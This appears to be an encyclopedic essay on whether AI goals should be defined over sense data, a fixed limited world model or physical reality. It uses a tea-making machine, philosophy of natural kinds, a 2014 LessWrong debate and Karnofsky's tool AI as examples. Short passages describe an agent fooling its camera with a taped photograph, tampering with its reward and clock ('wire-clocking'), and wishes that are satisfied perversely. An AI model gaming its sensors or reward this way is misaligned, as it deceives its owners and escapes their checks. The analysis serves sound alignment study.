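# Goals defined over a limited world model and goals defined over physical reality

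## What a goal is a function of

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions based on what it expects to follow from them. A person is an agent, and a chess program is one in a more limited sense. To form expectations, an agent needs a world model, an internal description it can use to predict the likely results of different actions. The kinds of things and states in a world model make up its ontology. A chess program's ontology has pieces, squares and whose turn it is. A cook's has kettles, cups and tea, while a particle physicist's has quarks (the constituents of protons and neutrons) and gluons (the particles that bind quarks together). The cook and the physicist can both describe the same kitchen correctly with no terms in common.

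The standard way to write down an agent's goal is a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for better. Together with a world model it settles what the agent should do. For each available action $a$, the model supplies a probability $P(s \mid a)$ for every outcome $s$. The agent weights the utility of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results, and takes the action with the highest total:

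$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_s P(s \mid a)\, U(s)$$

Calling $s$ an "outcome" does not specify the goal's domain, the set of things the function takes as input. Two people who agree that a machine should make tea can still disagree about that domain. $s$ could be a camera image, a state of the machine's own model, or an arrangement of matter in the kitchen. Each choice gives a different function, and a machine that does very well on one may do badly on another.

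The same $s$ appears twice in the formula, so the world model has to predict exactly the kind of thing that the utility function accepts. If the model predicts the states of cups and the utility function takes the states of quarks, the machine can't evaluate the formula until somebody supplies a translation.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of open problems in the theory of rational agents, contrasts two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees it only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and can hold the entire game in his mind. Emmy is "playing real life". She is part of the world she is trying to change, so she is smaller than it and has no room for an accurate, detailed model of it. Once Alexei knows which game he is playing, winning in his model is the same as winning in the game, so it hardly matters which one his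 goal is about. It matters for Emmy because she can succeed in her model without succeeding in the world. The survey's open problems include ontological crises, in which an agent realizes that its model, or even its goal, uses a different ontology from the real world's.

### Five domains for one tea machine

Take a kitchen machine with a camera, a thermometer and an arm, whose owner wants tea.

The quickest way to specify a goal is to define a utility function over sense data. For a tea-making machine, the function could take the stream of images and temperature readings and return a high number when the images show a cup of brown liquid and the thermometer reads 80 degrees. The machine already has all the data this function needs. But a photograph of a cup taped over the lens, with the thermometer in hot tap water, can produce the same input as tea, and the function must then return the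 same number. The best-known theoretical agent of this type is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learner. At each step, AIXI sends out an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward, both as inputs. It picks its actions for high expected reward over all the computable environments it might be in.

The owner could instead define the goal over states of the machine's model. Suppose the model has five variables: whether the kettle has water in it, how hot the water is, whether there are leaves in the pot, how many minutes they have steeped, and what is in the cup. The utility function returns 1 when the last variable is "tea" and 0 otherwise, which takes one line to write and which a computer can check instantly. A photograph over the lens might still mislead the machine about which state it is in, but the goal is no longer defined over the camera image. The function can't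 distinguish between two kitchens that the model describes identically. If the model has no variable for washing-up liquid, tea with washing-up liquid in it still counts as tea. And if the engineers later install a better model, one with chemical concentrations and no variable for the contents of the cup, the old utility function will have no input.

The owner presumably meant something about the kitchen. On that reading, the goal is a function of microstates, which are complete physical descriptions down to the smallest known parts. A photograph of tea and a cup of tea are very different arrangements of matter, so a function over microstates can assign them different values. But nobody can write that function. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the same observation about truth in his essay *Reductive Reference*, where he points out that nobody can write a function that compares a quark-level description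 of a brain believing "snow is white" with a quark-level description of a snowflake. People still have true beliefs about snow. Likewise, "there is tea in the cup" may still be a physical fact even though nobody can write the function for it.

A single moment may be too little, though. If the machine got the tea by taking a cup out of a neighbour's hand, the owner would object to the way it happened and not to the cup. To express that objection naturally, the function should take a whole physical history, the sequence of microstates from beginning to end. (In classical physics the complete state of a closed system fixes its past, so in principle a function over final states could do the job. It would have to reconstruct the theft from the present positions of molecules, and no one would choose to write a goal that way.)

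Histories include more than any other physical domain, but a function defined over them can still omit things the user cares about. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which resets time when the future scores badly on a function the user has defined. As a precaution, every such function gives a huge negative value to futures in which the user presses an Emergency Regret Button. In one future, the user reaches for the button, but a burning beam falls and crushes them before they can press it. That future scores very well because the button stays unpressed and the function doesn't account for the user's survival, though a function over histories could.

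The remaining option leaves the tea out of the goal's domain. The owner types a question $Q$, "how do I make tea?", the machine returns a text $A$, and an answer score $f(Q, A)$ rates $A$ as an answer to $Q$. A good recipe gets the same score whether somebody follows it or leaves it unread, because the domain of $f$ includes nothing that happens in the kitchen.

### Microstates and coarse descriptions

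The model-state option and the physical-state option are more closely related than they look, and a toy case shows how. Imagine a cup in which only three molecules matter, the ones that give tea its colour. Each is either still in the leaf (write 0) or out in the water (write 1). That gives eight microstates, from 000 to 111. Now call the cup "tea" if at least two of the three molecules are in the water, and "water" otherwise:

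| Coarse description | Microstates |
|---|---|
| water | 000, 001, 010, 100 |
| tea | 011, 101, 110, 111 |

This is a coarse description: it groups many microstates together and ignores the differences among them. Let $c$ be the rule that takes each microstate $x$ to its group. If the owner has a utility function $u$ over the two groups, $c$ turns it into a utility function over all eight microstates:

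$$U(x) = u(c(x))$$

A goal defined over microstates can't always be converted into one defined over groups of microstates. An owner who cared about the first molecule in particular, and so valued 111 above 011, could not express this preference with any function over "tea" and "water", because both microstates are in the same group.

There are 127 ways to divide eight microstates into two non-empty groups. One of them puts 000, 011, 101 and 110 in one group and the rest in the other. This is a well-defined description of the cup, but it doesn't help anyone make tea. Nothing in the list of microstates makes one division better than another. Which grouping matters depends on what people care about, which groupings are good for predicting things, or both.

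In the toy case, $c$ is trivial (count the ones). A real 250-millilitre cup holds around $8 \times 10^{24}$ molecules of water, and nobody has $c$ for it. People can sometimes state facts about matter without mentioning its smallest parts. In *Mixed Reference*, Yudkowsky gives the example of a table with two piles of apples and the claim that the product of the two apple numbers is six. The arithmetic gives a single output for any such table, and requiring that output to be six rules out a great many arrangements of the physical universe. He describes this as running a logical function over the physical universe. The example explains what the claim means, but it is less help to someone who has to build the function, because counting apples requires a way to identify them, which is $c$ again.

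So "make tea" can mean $u$ alone, which is a condition on the states of a model, or $u$ combined with $c$, which is a condition on matter. Most disagreement about goals and models is over whether anyone needs $c$ and how a machine could come to have it.

### The exchange of January 2014

The question came up in roughly this form on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Google was buying DeepMind, which Shane Legg had co-founded to build general AI, and by 27 January 2014 the forum had a thread titled *Google may be trying to take over the world*. Much of the thread is an argument about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warned that a powerful AI with a badly specified goal could cause disaster.

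One of the two main participants in the relevant part of the discussion, who mentions professional training in areas such as compilers and theorem proving, thought MIRI had a real point but had obscured it with stories about genies misreading wishes. This participant preferred to talk about functions, such as a score in some narrow task, which would be all the AI wants even though a person wants other things out of life too.

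The other asked, "What's the domain of this function?", and added that mathematical functions don't readily take the real world as an input. The second writer was very probably the user private_messaging. A third participant attributes a remark about "autodidacts" to that user, and the person who made that remark later proposes the term "wire-clocking". The term describes a failure in which a machine that can tamper with its reward could also tamper with the clock that adds reward up over time, and would then have no reason to protect itself any further. The comment about tea refers back to that discussion.

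The first participant wrote that in current models, the domain of a goal is symbols. AIXI treats the universe as a Turing machine (an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape) whose output tape feeds into AIXI. The participant said that no existing design took the entire real world as the input to a goal like "maximize paperclips", and called that idea a fantasy. But people want machines they can direct at particular problems. The danger, in the participant's view, was that they would use the early, clumsy systems to build ones that accept goals about the world, and somebody would then leave something out of a goal.

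To private_messaging, this was a long chain of assumptions. The world is complex and poorly understood, so tying a machine's goals to it looked like a bad way to make the machine useful, and the argument gave no reason to expect engineers to do so. An Oracle, for example, need not maximize anything real. "Oracle" was the forum's established word for a system that answers questions instead of acting. Yudkowsky had described it in *Dreams of Friendliness* as an idea that people keep reinventing, and had suggested that a naive version might fail by filling the universe with tiny users who ask tiny questions. That failure requires a goal whose domain includes users and the universe.

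The first participant replied that people can easily picture a man in a box who answers questions, but that nobody had yet proposed a formal algorithm for an Oracle, and that anyone who wanted to be believed should produce one. They should also prove that the algorithm can output text, that it can learn about the world in a very general way from data, and that it has no optimization criterion of its own.

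private_messaging responded with the answer score $f(Q, A)$, admitting that nobody knows what a good $f$ looks like, but pointing out that nobody can write a function that picks out tea from a description of elementary particles either. Strictly speaking, this fails the challenge, because a system that searches for the answer with the highest $f$ has $f$ as its optimization criterion, and the response included no algorithm or proof. But it moved the argument from whether a system has a criterion to what the criterion is a function of. The first participant seems to have been content with that, and called the proposal a good model, in effect a reinforcement learner (a system that learns from reward) whose only output is text.

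A further comment, evidently also by private_messaging, suggested that, given some means of communication other than natural language, one could express a goal such as "find a cure for cancer" as a function over a "fixed, limited model of the world". A computer could then search that model for a way to reach the desired state while people watched. "Fixed" means that nobody updates the model once the search has begun. The search is also not connected to anything that could act on the real world.

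Four positions are worth considering. One, taken in the cancer comment, is that people should state a goal as a condition on a fixed, limited model, where they can write it down and inspect the results. Some hold instead that a goal has to be about the world outside the model, because the patients and the tea are there and any model of them may be wrong. Others expect that different models of the same world will largely share their concepts if they predict it well, so a goal stated in terms of one model can carry over to the next. It may also be possible to avoid defining the outcome at all, by scoring answers to questions and letting people decide what to do with the answers.

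## Why tea is hard to define

The four positions differ on whether anyone needs the rule $c$, which sorts arrangements of matter into tea and everything else. The rule is hard to write for several unrelated reasons. A cup has far too many microstates to list, and some drinks are borderline cases. Whether a liquid counts as tea also seems to depend partly on where it came from and what people meant to do with it, which nobody can learn by inspecting the liquid.

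### The number of microstates

Pietroski's *Semantic Internalism*, an essay about what words mean, cites US Department of Agriculture data showing that tea is 99.7 percent water. For a rough count, a 250-gram cup can be treated as pure water. A mole of water weighs 18.015 grams and contains $6.022 \times 10^{23}$ molecules, so the cup holds 13.9 moles, or about $8.4 \times 10^{24}$ molecules.

To get from molecules to microstates, one can use entropy, which chemists work out from measurements of heat. Ludwig Boltzmann's relation $S = k_B \ln W$ connects the entropy $S$ of a substance to $W$, the number of microstates compatible with its temperature, pressure and amount. Liquid water at 25 degrees has a standard entropy of about 69.95 joules per kelvin per mole. The cup's 13.9 moles therefore have an entropy of about 971 joules per kelvin, and dividing by Boltzmann's constant gives

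$$\ln W = \frac{971}{1.381 \times 10^{-23}} \approx 7.0 \times 10^{25}$$

$W$ is therefore a number with about $3 \times 10^{25}$ digits. If each water molecule could carry one digit, writing $W$ down would take more than three and a half cups of water, and that would only give the number of microstates, without listing any of them. Hot tea has a higher entropy than cool water, so it has even more microstates. Describing it in terms of quarks and gluons would not reduce the count.

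A definition of tea therefore has to be a rule rather than a list. That alone isn't much of an obstacle. "At least 200 grams of water" is a short rule that covers a vast number of microstates, and a thermometer sorts microstates by temperature without anyone listing them.

But groupings with short rules are rare. There are $2^W$ ways to pick out a set of microstates and only $2^n$ rules of $n$ bits, so almost every grouping needs a rule about as long as the list itself. Tea must be an exception, at least roughly, since children learn to recognize it from a few examples. But the rule they learn uses colour, smell, taste and who is holding the teapot, and it need not translate into a short rule about the positions of molecules. A commenter in *Google may be trying to take over the world* argues that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, has no formalization substantially simpler than the actual program.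 Likewise, the shortest accurate rule for tea may be about as long as a description of whatever in the brain recognizes it.

### Borderline cups

If you add water to a cup of tea a spoonful at a time, it will no longer be tea by the time it fills a bathtub, but no competent English speaker could say which spoonful made the difference. A utility function can handle this vagueness because it returns a number rather than a yes or no. It could fall smoothly from 1 to 0 as the tea gets weaker. The machine's owner would still have to choose the curve, and if the machine also tried to save tea leaves, it would make the tea as weak as the curve allowed.

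A sliding scale works less well for chamomile tea, which contains nothing from the tea plant, *Camellia sinensis*. It would be odd to call it half tea. It is fully tea in one sense of the word (a hot infusion of plant material) and not tea at all in another. In *Water is and is not H2O*, Tobia, Newman and Knobe distinguish graded membership from what they call dual character. In graded membership, a thing meets a single standard to some degree, as a tree stump might be sort of a chair. In dual character, a thing can completely meet one standard and completely fail another. Someone writing a goal for the second kind of case has to pick a sense of the word rather than assign a number between 0 and 1.

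Cold brew is black tea left in cold water in the refrigerator overnight. It comes from the right plant and tastes of tea, and most people would call it tea. But an owner who asks for tea on a cold morning and gets a glass of cold brew could fairly complain, because the owner meant hot tea without saying so.

One might hope that a threshold on composition would at least keep tea apart from water. Pietroski, who had a laboratory analyse the water from his own well, collects figures that rule this out:

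| Liquid | Percentage of H₂O |
|---|---|
| Club soda | 99.9 |
| Tea | 99.7 |
| Diet cola | 99.54 |
| Pietroski's well water | 99.4 |
| Coffee | 99.39 |
| Espresso | 97.8 |
| Sea water | 96.5 |
| Bud Light | 95.0 |
| Distilled vinegar | 94.78 |

Any minimum low enough to include the well water also includes tea, and one low enough to include seawater also includes espresso. The obvious fix is to consider what the other 0.3 percent consists of, not its amount. Caffeine and the other compounds from tea leaves would then identify a liquid as tea, and every row of the table would be classified correctly.

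### Two cups with the same contents

The repair fails on an example from the linguist Noam Chomsky's *Language and Nature* (1995), which Pietroski quotes. Somebody fills cup 1 from the tap and dips a tea bag into it, which makes it a cup of tea. Somebody fills cup 2 from a tap connected to a reservoir into which tea has been dumped, say as a new kind of purifier. Chomsky judges that cup 2 contains water with tea as an impurity, even if a chemist can't distinguish its contents from those of cup 1. Herates a third cup, made by dipping a tea bag into pure H₂O, as tea, though it may have a higher concentration of H₂O than what comes out of the tap.

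Suppose $T$ is a function that takes the microstate $x$ of the liquid in a cup and returns 1 for tea and 0 for anything else. Two real cups will never have the same microstate, but if their liquids are chemically identical, any microstate that cup 1 could be in, cup 2 could be in too. If both are in $x$, then by Chomsky's judgement $T(x)$ must be 1 for cup 1 and 0 for cup 2, but a function can't return two values for one input. Better instruments don't help, because what distinguishes the cups lies outside the liquid they would measure.

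The function can still exist if its domain is larger. Let $h$ be a physical history long enough to include the reservoir, the tea bag and the people who used them. The two cups have different histories, so $T(h)$ can differ between them. Chomsky's example involves a purpose (purifying) as well as a source, and a purpose is harder to locate in a physical history than a tea bag. But if people's intentions are states of their brains, the history includes the purpose too. On this view, whether something is tea can be an entirely physical matter, as long as "physical" covers more than the liquid. The rule is then much harder to specify, because it has to identify brewing and purifying in order to identify tea.

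Not everyone accepts the judgement about cup 2. *Many a slip between cup and lip*, a review in Times Higher Education, calls the example a "linguistic illusion" and attributes it to a non-standard definition of water. A reader who agrees can say that this town has tea coming out of its taps, in which case composition is enough to define tea. Dictionaries give Chomsky some support, however. The Oxford English Dictionary entry that William Lycan quotes in *The meaning of "water"* (2006) starts by identifying water by where it is found, as the liquid of seas, lakes and rivers, which falls as rain and issues from springs. Lycan's subtitle calls the meaning of the word an unsolved problem.

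The meaning of "tea" can also differ from what the owner of a kitchen machine wants, which is mostly something to drink. If the machine heated and served the contents of cup 2 and the drink tasted right, plenty of owners would be satisfied. Their goal would then depend only on what is in the cup, even if the definition of "tea" depends on more than that. Other people care about where a drink came from. *Psychological aspects of the rejection of recycled water* (Rozin, Haddad and colleagues, 2015) reports a survey of over 2,000 Americans about drinking water recovered from wastewater, and attributes public resistance largely to psychology. Opponents use the phrase "toilet to tap", which describes the water's past and leaves out its present contents. They can agree that it is water and still not want to drink it, and that preference matters more for a utility function than the name does.

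### Does the physical kind settle it?

A well-known school of philosophy holds that composition does settle what counts as water, whatever people think. Its central example is Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth (1975), a planet just like Earth except that the clear, drinkable liquid in its rivers is made of another compound, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, English speakers on both planets would associate the same look and taste with the word "water". Yet Putnam held that the word refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) gives the usual explanation that the stuff in the natural history of the word was H₂O on one planet and XYZ on the other. When chemists later discovered that water is H₂O, they didn't change the word's meaning. Putnam counted the substance itself as part of that meaning, as *Putnam's Theory of Natural Kinds and Their Names is Not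 the Same as Kripke's* (2007) explains.

This theory also involves history, but of the word rather than the sample. Once the early speakers have fixed which substance they are talking about, any sample of that substance qualifies, wherever it came from. This should appeal to somebody building a machine, who could point to a few samples and say "anything with the same underlying nature as these" without knowing what that nature is. Diamond, a regular arrangement of carbon atoms, looks like an easy case. The underlying nature still has to include how the atoms are connected. Needham (2000) points out that having the same composition isn't enough to make two substances the same kind, because isomers contain the same elements in the same proportions but have different properties. For example, ethanol and dimethyl ether are both C₂H₆O, but only ethanol makes people drunk.

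This school could deal with the two cups by using the linguist Barbara Abbott's reply to similar cases. *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask* (Mazzuca, Arcovito and colleagues, 2025) summarizes her argument that coffee and mineral water are both water, and that people call coffee something else because the other name is more informative and reflects their interests. By the same reasoning, both of Chomsky's cups contain water with the same things dissolved in it, and cup 1 merely has an extra name. This may well save the view that composition determines what counts as water. It helps less when somebody asks for tea, because they are using the extra name, which cup 1 has because somebody was making a drink.

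Pietroski rejects the Twin Earth verdict, which he considers a hypothesis rather than data. He imagines a planet whose scientists find that everything they call "mud" has a single molecular structure. They could introduce a strict scientific concept of mud, but he sees no reason they couldn't also use the word for Earth's assorted muds. He thinks "water" works the same way. The word gives access to a family of concepts, including the chemist's and others about what the stuff is for and where it comes from.

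### What people count as water

Tobia and colleagues tested whether ordinary speakers share Putnam's verdict. They recruited 600 people online and gave each a story about gold, tigers or water. In the water story, the liquid on Twin Earth had a different chemical make-up from water, and it either looked and behaved just like water or did not. Participants then chose among three statements: that the liquid is water, that it isn't, or that there is a sense in which it is and a sense in which it ultimately isn't. The researchers dropped everyone who failed the comprehension questions, which left 391 people. When the liquid looked like water, 54 percent chose the two-sense answer, 25 percent said that it wasn't water and 21 percent said that it was. When it didn't look like water, 81 percent said that it wasn't.

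Putnam's verdict and its opposite were both minority answers. The wording of the third option may have led more people to choose it, since it let them agree with both sides. But when participants in a follow-up rated its two halves separately, those who read about a lookalike leaned slightly towards both, with averages of 4.73 and 4.39 on a scale from 1 to 7. In another experiment, people gave more weight to the deeper properties when the setting was scientific. A request for water may therefore call for different functions at a laboratory bench and at a dinner table.

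*Water Is Not H2O* (Malt, 1994) used four experiments with 159 undergraduates, rather than science fiction, to test whether people decide what to call "water" mainly by whether they think it is H₂O. If they do, their beliefs about H₂O content should predict their use of the word. In the first experiment, participants estimated the percentage of H₂O in a range of liquids, only some of which people call water. In the second, participants rated how typical the various waters were, how central they were to human life and how often they came across them. In the third, participants judged how similar pairs of waters were, and in the fourth, they judged whether sentences that used "water" in different senses sounded acceptable.

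The estimates could have supported any of three versions of the chemical view. The strictest counts only pure H₂O as water. A looser one requires H₂O to be the main ingredient, and the loosest requires only that everything people call water contain a higher percentage of H₂O than everything they don't. According to Mazzuca and colleagues, Malt's results contradicted all three. Participants gave lower estimates on average for the liquids that people don't call water, but they put most of them above 50 percent, and the two sets of estimates overlapped substantially. For example, Tobia and colleagues note that participants put tea at 91 percent H₂O and salt water at 83 percent. Judging by Pietroski's figures for tea and seawater, both estimates are too low but in the right order. The other experiments suggested that a liquid's use, location and source help determine whether it counts as water.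 Malt also found signs that "water" has a strict sense for the pure substance and a general one that covers mixtures.

Her participants had little reason to know the true percentages, but this doesn't damage her argument, which is about what people believe. Abbott's reply raises a more serious problem. If people think of tea as water and merely call it something else, a study of which liquids people call "water" won't detect this. The psychologist Paul Bloom has proposed a compromise in which water is a hybrid concept, partly a natural kind with a chemical essence and partly like an artifact with a function.

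Malt suspected that people who work with chemicals might answer differently. Mazzuca and colleagues repeated and extended her experiments with Italian chemists and laypeople, and found that composition plays a larger part in the chemists' concept of water, though their H₂O estimates and ratings show only a partial shift towards it. The stimuli came from a word game in which 17 Italian speakers guessed unusual kinds of water. About a quarter of them suggested white spirit, which contains no water but is called *acquaragia* in Italian, a name that starts with the word for water. Mazzuca and colleagues also describe an earlier comparison of ten countries by Edouard Machery's group, in which Indian and Indonesian participants relied less on hidden composition than Americans did when they judged a water lookalike, and people with more education relied more on composition.

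All of these studies are about water, which should be easier to define than tea because it has a chemical formula. Even so, speakers use the word differently depending on their training and country, and a single speaker may have two standards. Someone who wants to give a machine the ordinary concept has to decide whose concept to use before asking how closely a language model's categories match people's.

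### Two standards for tea

The tea trade needs working definitions, so the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has published some for particular purposes. ISO 3720 specifies what sellers may call black tea. It must be made solely from the tender leaves, buds and shoots of *Camellia sinensis*, by acceptable processes such as withering, leaf breaking, aeration and drying. The standard also sets chemical requirements, including limits on ash and fibre and a minimum for how much of the leaf dissolves in water.

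ISO 3103 is about the drink, and gives a method for preparing tea so that professional tasters can compare leaves. The taster puts two grams of leaf for every 100 millilitres of water into a porcelain or earthenware pot, pours in freshly boiling water, waits six minutes and empties the liquor into a bowl. Milk is optional. The standards differ in what they let through:

| Item | ISO 3720, black tea | ISO 3103, liquor for tasting |
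|---|---|---|
| Black tea leaf in a sealed tin | Admits | Excludes, since nobody has brewed it |
| Chamomile, dried or brewed | Excludes | Excludes |
| Green tea brewed by the tasters' method | Excludes | Admits |
| Black tea steeped in cold water overnight | Admits the leaf only | Excludes |
| Chomsky's cup 2 | Excludes | Excludes |

Chomsky's cup 1 also fails ISO 3103 if the tea bag went into cold tap water. The standard is meant to make one taster's bowl comparable with another's, and it doesn't imply that a weaker or colder drink isn't tea.

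Both committees settled the borderline cases by decree, and both defined tea partly by how it is made. A synthetic leaf molecularly identical to a real one would pass every chemical test in ISO 3720 and still not be black tea, because it never grew on the plant. ISO 3103 barely describes the finished drink. It specifies a procedure, most of which a machine could check with a scale, a thermometer and a clock. An owner could reasonably give a machine this procedure as its goal, but would get a strong cup every time, because the method is designed to expose faults in the leaf rather than to please the drinker. The standards also rely on words such as "leaf", "bud" and "pot", which people already know how to apply but nobody has written as functions of microstates either.

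### Multiple realizability and real patterns

"Pot" is even harder to define physically than "tea". Two cups of tea contain similar molecules, while a pot can be porcelain, steel or glass. Philosophers call it multiple realizability when the same higher-level kind can occur in physically different forms. Putnam used the idea in the 1960s to argue that pain can't be identical to one type of brain state, since an octopus can presumably be in pain and its brain is very different from a mammal's. He therefore held that physical make-up determines whether something is water but not whether it is pain.

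Jerry Fodor's *Special Sciences* (1974) extended the argument to sciences such as economics. Monetary exchanges can involve strings of shells, dollar bills or signatures on cheques. Each exchange is a physical event, and economists can state general laws about such exchanges. But a physicist who tried to define "monetary exchange" would end up with an enormous list of alternatives that have nothing interesting in common physically. If Fodor is right, a physical definition of a pot, or of brewing, would probably be a similar list, which could exist and still be useless to anyone who has to write it down.

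Jaegwon Kim objected in 1992 that a kind with such varied realizations might not be a proper scientific kind. His example was jade, which turned out to be two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. A property found in many samples of jadeite may not hold for the next piece of jade, which could be nephrite. The objection works well against jade but has less force against pots, because what people want to predict about a pot (that it will hold hot water and can be poured from) depends on its shape and stiffness, which pots made of different materials have in common.

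In *Real Patterns*, Daniel Dennett (1991) also uses prediction to test when a coarse description picks out something real. Suppose a grid of 900 black or white dots shows a row of vertical bars, with 1 percent of the dots flipped at random. Sending the grid dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending "bars" with their width, and then the locations of the nine wrong dots at ten bits each, takes 90 bits plus a short message. Dennett counts the pattern as real, whether or not anyone has noticed it, because there is a more efficient description than the dot-by-dot one. If half of the dots are flipped at random, the saving disappears and so does the pattern. An observer may also leave some errors unlisted in exchange for a description that is quick to use.

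"There is hot tea in the cup" does well on this test. In a few words, it lets a person predict that the liquid will cool, that it will stain a tablecloth, and that a guest will probably drink it, without knowing the position of any molecule. The grouping of 000, 011, 101 and 110 from the three-molecule cup does badly, because a person who knows that a cup belongs to that group can predict almost nothing about how it will look or taste, or what anyone will do with it.

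The test gives no way to choose between patterns that both pass. Black tea in the sense of ISO 3720 supports good predictions about shipments, and hot plant infusions in general support good predictions about what people order in cafés. Dennett accepted that two observers could pick out different patterns in the same data, each with its own errors, and that both patterns could be real. An owner who wants only one of them has to say which. The result also depends on which data someone is trying to predict. The difference between Chomsky's two cups doesn't help predict the behaviour of the liquid alone, since both liquids will cool and stain in the same way. But it helps a lot in predicting what happens in the town. Someone who knows that the tea came from the reservoir can predict what will come out of the neighbours' taps, and that people will phone the water company.

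## The case for stating goals inside a fixed, limited model

Defenders of this position can accept all the reasons tea is hard to define. Doctors and engineers also have no rule that sorts arrangements of matter into "healthy" and "ill" or "bridge" and "rubble", yet they calculate useful plans by describing what they want in terms of a few quantities. Someone who wants a cure could likewise build a model with a few variables, state the goal as a condition on them, have a computer search for a plan that meets the condition, and then decide whether to try it. The goal only has to be a function over the model's states. Nobody needs the rule $c$, because the people who build the model and carry out the plan connect the model to matter themselves, as they do whenever they read a chart or measure out a drug.

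### The procedure of 2014

The cancer comment in *Google may be trying to take over the world* starts with a computer learning a model from data, roughly as in Solomonoff induction. This idealized prediction method considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. No computer can carry it out in full, so the comment adds that in practice people would control how precise each part of the model is. A cancer model might track tumour cells and drug doses closely, represent the rest of the patient with a single toxicity figure, and leave out the hospital.

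People then stop updating the model, an important step that the comment mentions only in passing. If learning continued during the search, it could replace the variable that the utility function depends on. Freezing the model prevents this. It also means that new data cannot change any plan's score, so gathering more would not help the search. People who inspect the result also see the same model that the search used.

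Next, the computer searches for an input that brings the model to the desired state:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a U(M(a))$$

Here $a$ is a candidate plan and $M(a)$ is what the frozen model predicts if someone follows that plan. (If the model predicts probabilities, $M(a)$ is the whole distribution and $U$ can return an average.)

Finally, people look at the result through a visualizer. For a model with named variables, a graph may be enough. Some models are opaque, meaning that people can't interpret their internal numbers. For these, the comment proposes requiring the model to learn to predict the view from a camera that people can move anywhere, so they can look around the predicted future. A camera would show a patient getting out of bed but might not show a damaged liver, so a cancer model would also need to predict blood tests and scans. Throughout this process, the program has no "real world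 manipulator" such as a robot arm or a drug pump.

### A tumour in the model

Suppose a tumour has $10^9$ identical cells. On each day of treatment, the patient takes a full dose of a drug, a half dose or nothing. At full dose the number of cells halves every 3 days, and at half dose it halves every 6. If $D$ is the total dose so far, counting a full-dose day as 1 and a half-dose day as ½, the number of cells left is

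$$N = 10^9 \times 2^{-D/3}$$

Toxicity in this model is $D$, which must not exceed 100. The goal is to get below one cell in the fewest days, so $U$ returns minus the number of days a plan takes, or −1,000 if the plan exceeds the toxicity limit or hasn't succeeded within 200 days.

Going from $10^9$ cells to one takes $\log_2 10^9 \approx 29.9$ halvings, or 89.7 days at full dose. Since the model works in whole days, the search returns 90 days at full dose:

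| Plan | Days to get below one cell | Toxicity | Cells left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dose, stopping after 89 days | Never | 89 | 1.17 |
| Full dose every day | 90 | 90 | 0.93 |
| Full and half doses on alternate days | 120 | 90 | 0.93 |
| Half dose every day | 180 | 90 | 0.93 |

Even this tiny model allows $3^{200}$ plans, about $10^{95}$, far too many to try one at a time. But the number of cells depends only on the total dose, so the program can treat all plans that reach the same total by the same day as one. This leaves 40,401 combinations of day and total dose, which a laptop can check almost instantly.

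If the toxicity limit had been 80, the program would have found no successful plan, because every successful plan has a total dose of at least 90. That result would also be useful, because a doctor could then look for a different drug without anyone having tried this one on a patient.

### Why the search is not about the patient

$U$ is an ordinary computable function here because its input, $M(a)$, is a list of numbers in the computer's memory, giving the cell count and toxicity for each day. $U$ compares some of these numbers with 1 and 100 and returns another number. It doesn't have to recognize a tumour, so the problems that made tea hard to define don't come up.

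The search involves nothing outside the model. If we renamed the tumour cells "litres in a reservoir" and the toxicity "pumping costs", the program would return the same 90 days. The result would also be the same if the patient recovered or died while the program was running. The names are there so that people know what to do with the answer.

It follows that the program can't raise a plan's score by doing anything to the patient, the doctor or its own hardware, since none of them are in $M$. The tumour search has no equivalent of the photograph taped over the kitchen machine's lens, only dose schedules and their predicted results. (The program can still find a schedule that scores well because $M$ is wrong, and real tumour cells are not identical.)

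private_messaging makes a similar point about software that improves software. An optimizer can take its own source code as input and make it faster without any idea that the code is its own, since it works on that code as it would on any other. So even self-improvement, which plays a large part in arguments about dangerous AI, doesn't require a goal about a real object called "me".

The argument is weaker when the model is learned rather than built by hand. Another comment in the thread points out that the guarantees for Solomonoff induction cover its predictions and not "the internal stuff inside the model". A learned model could predict a patient's blood tests extremely well without having a variable for the number of tumour cells, so this $U$ would lack the input it needs. The movable camera lets people look into an opaque model, but the 2014 comment doesn't suggest a comparable way to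 write a goal over one. The position is therefore most convincing when people choose the variables themselves or can force the learning process to keep the ones they need, which some current research programmes try to do.

### Karnofsky's tool AI

The idea of a program that plans without acting predates 2014. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, defended a version of it in a phone call and emails with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and major donor to MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. In the published exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Karnofsky argues that if a computer can calculate what the world would look like after each possible action, its programmers can have it report the results instead of acting on them.

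Tallinn suggested that such a machine could still destroy the world if asked an ambiguous question, and cited *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. Karnofsky thought the essay's analysis applied well to a machine designed to bring about an outcome, but said his was "simply designed to report". He compared it to Google Maps, which displays a route to the destination you enter but doesn't drive the car. If you don't like the route, you can ask for one that uses a particular road, or change the destination. The comparison also suits the 2014 procedure, since a road map is a limited model of a country and being the shortest route is a condition on the map.

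Three days later Karnofsky sent Tallinn some pseudocode, an outline of a program in something between English and a programming language. With the names changed, it amounts to this:

```
U = interpret(request)
best_score = -infinity
for a in possible_actions:
    score = U(predict(a, data))
    if score > best_score:
        best, best_score = a, score
report(best)
```

`predict` corresponds to $M$, and the loop computes $\arg\max_a U(M(a))$. Karnofsky specified that both the data and the list of actions are fixed. `report` opens a display, like the one in Google Maps, that breaks the best action into parts and shows predictions for different times and assumptions. A programmer could make this program act by replacing only the last line with `execute(best)`.

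Karnofsky built on this in his 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, and *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* contains the relevant part. He calls a program a "tool" if it ends with a report and an "agent" if it ends by carrying out the action. If the programmers can separate the scoring from the step that follows, they can choose which kind to build. Watson, IBM's question-answering system, gave its answers aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could equally well have displayed its top candidate answers with their scores and let somebody else respond.

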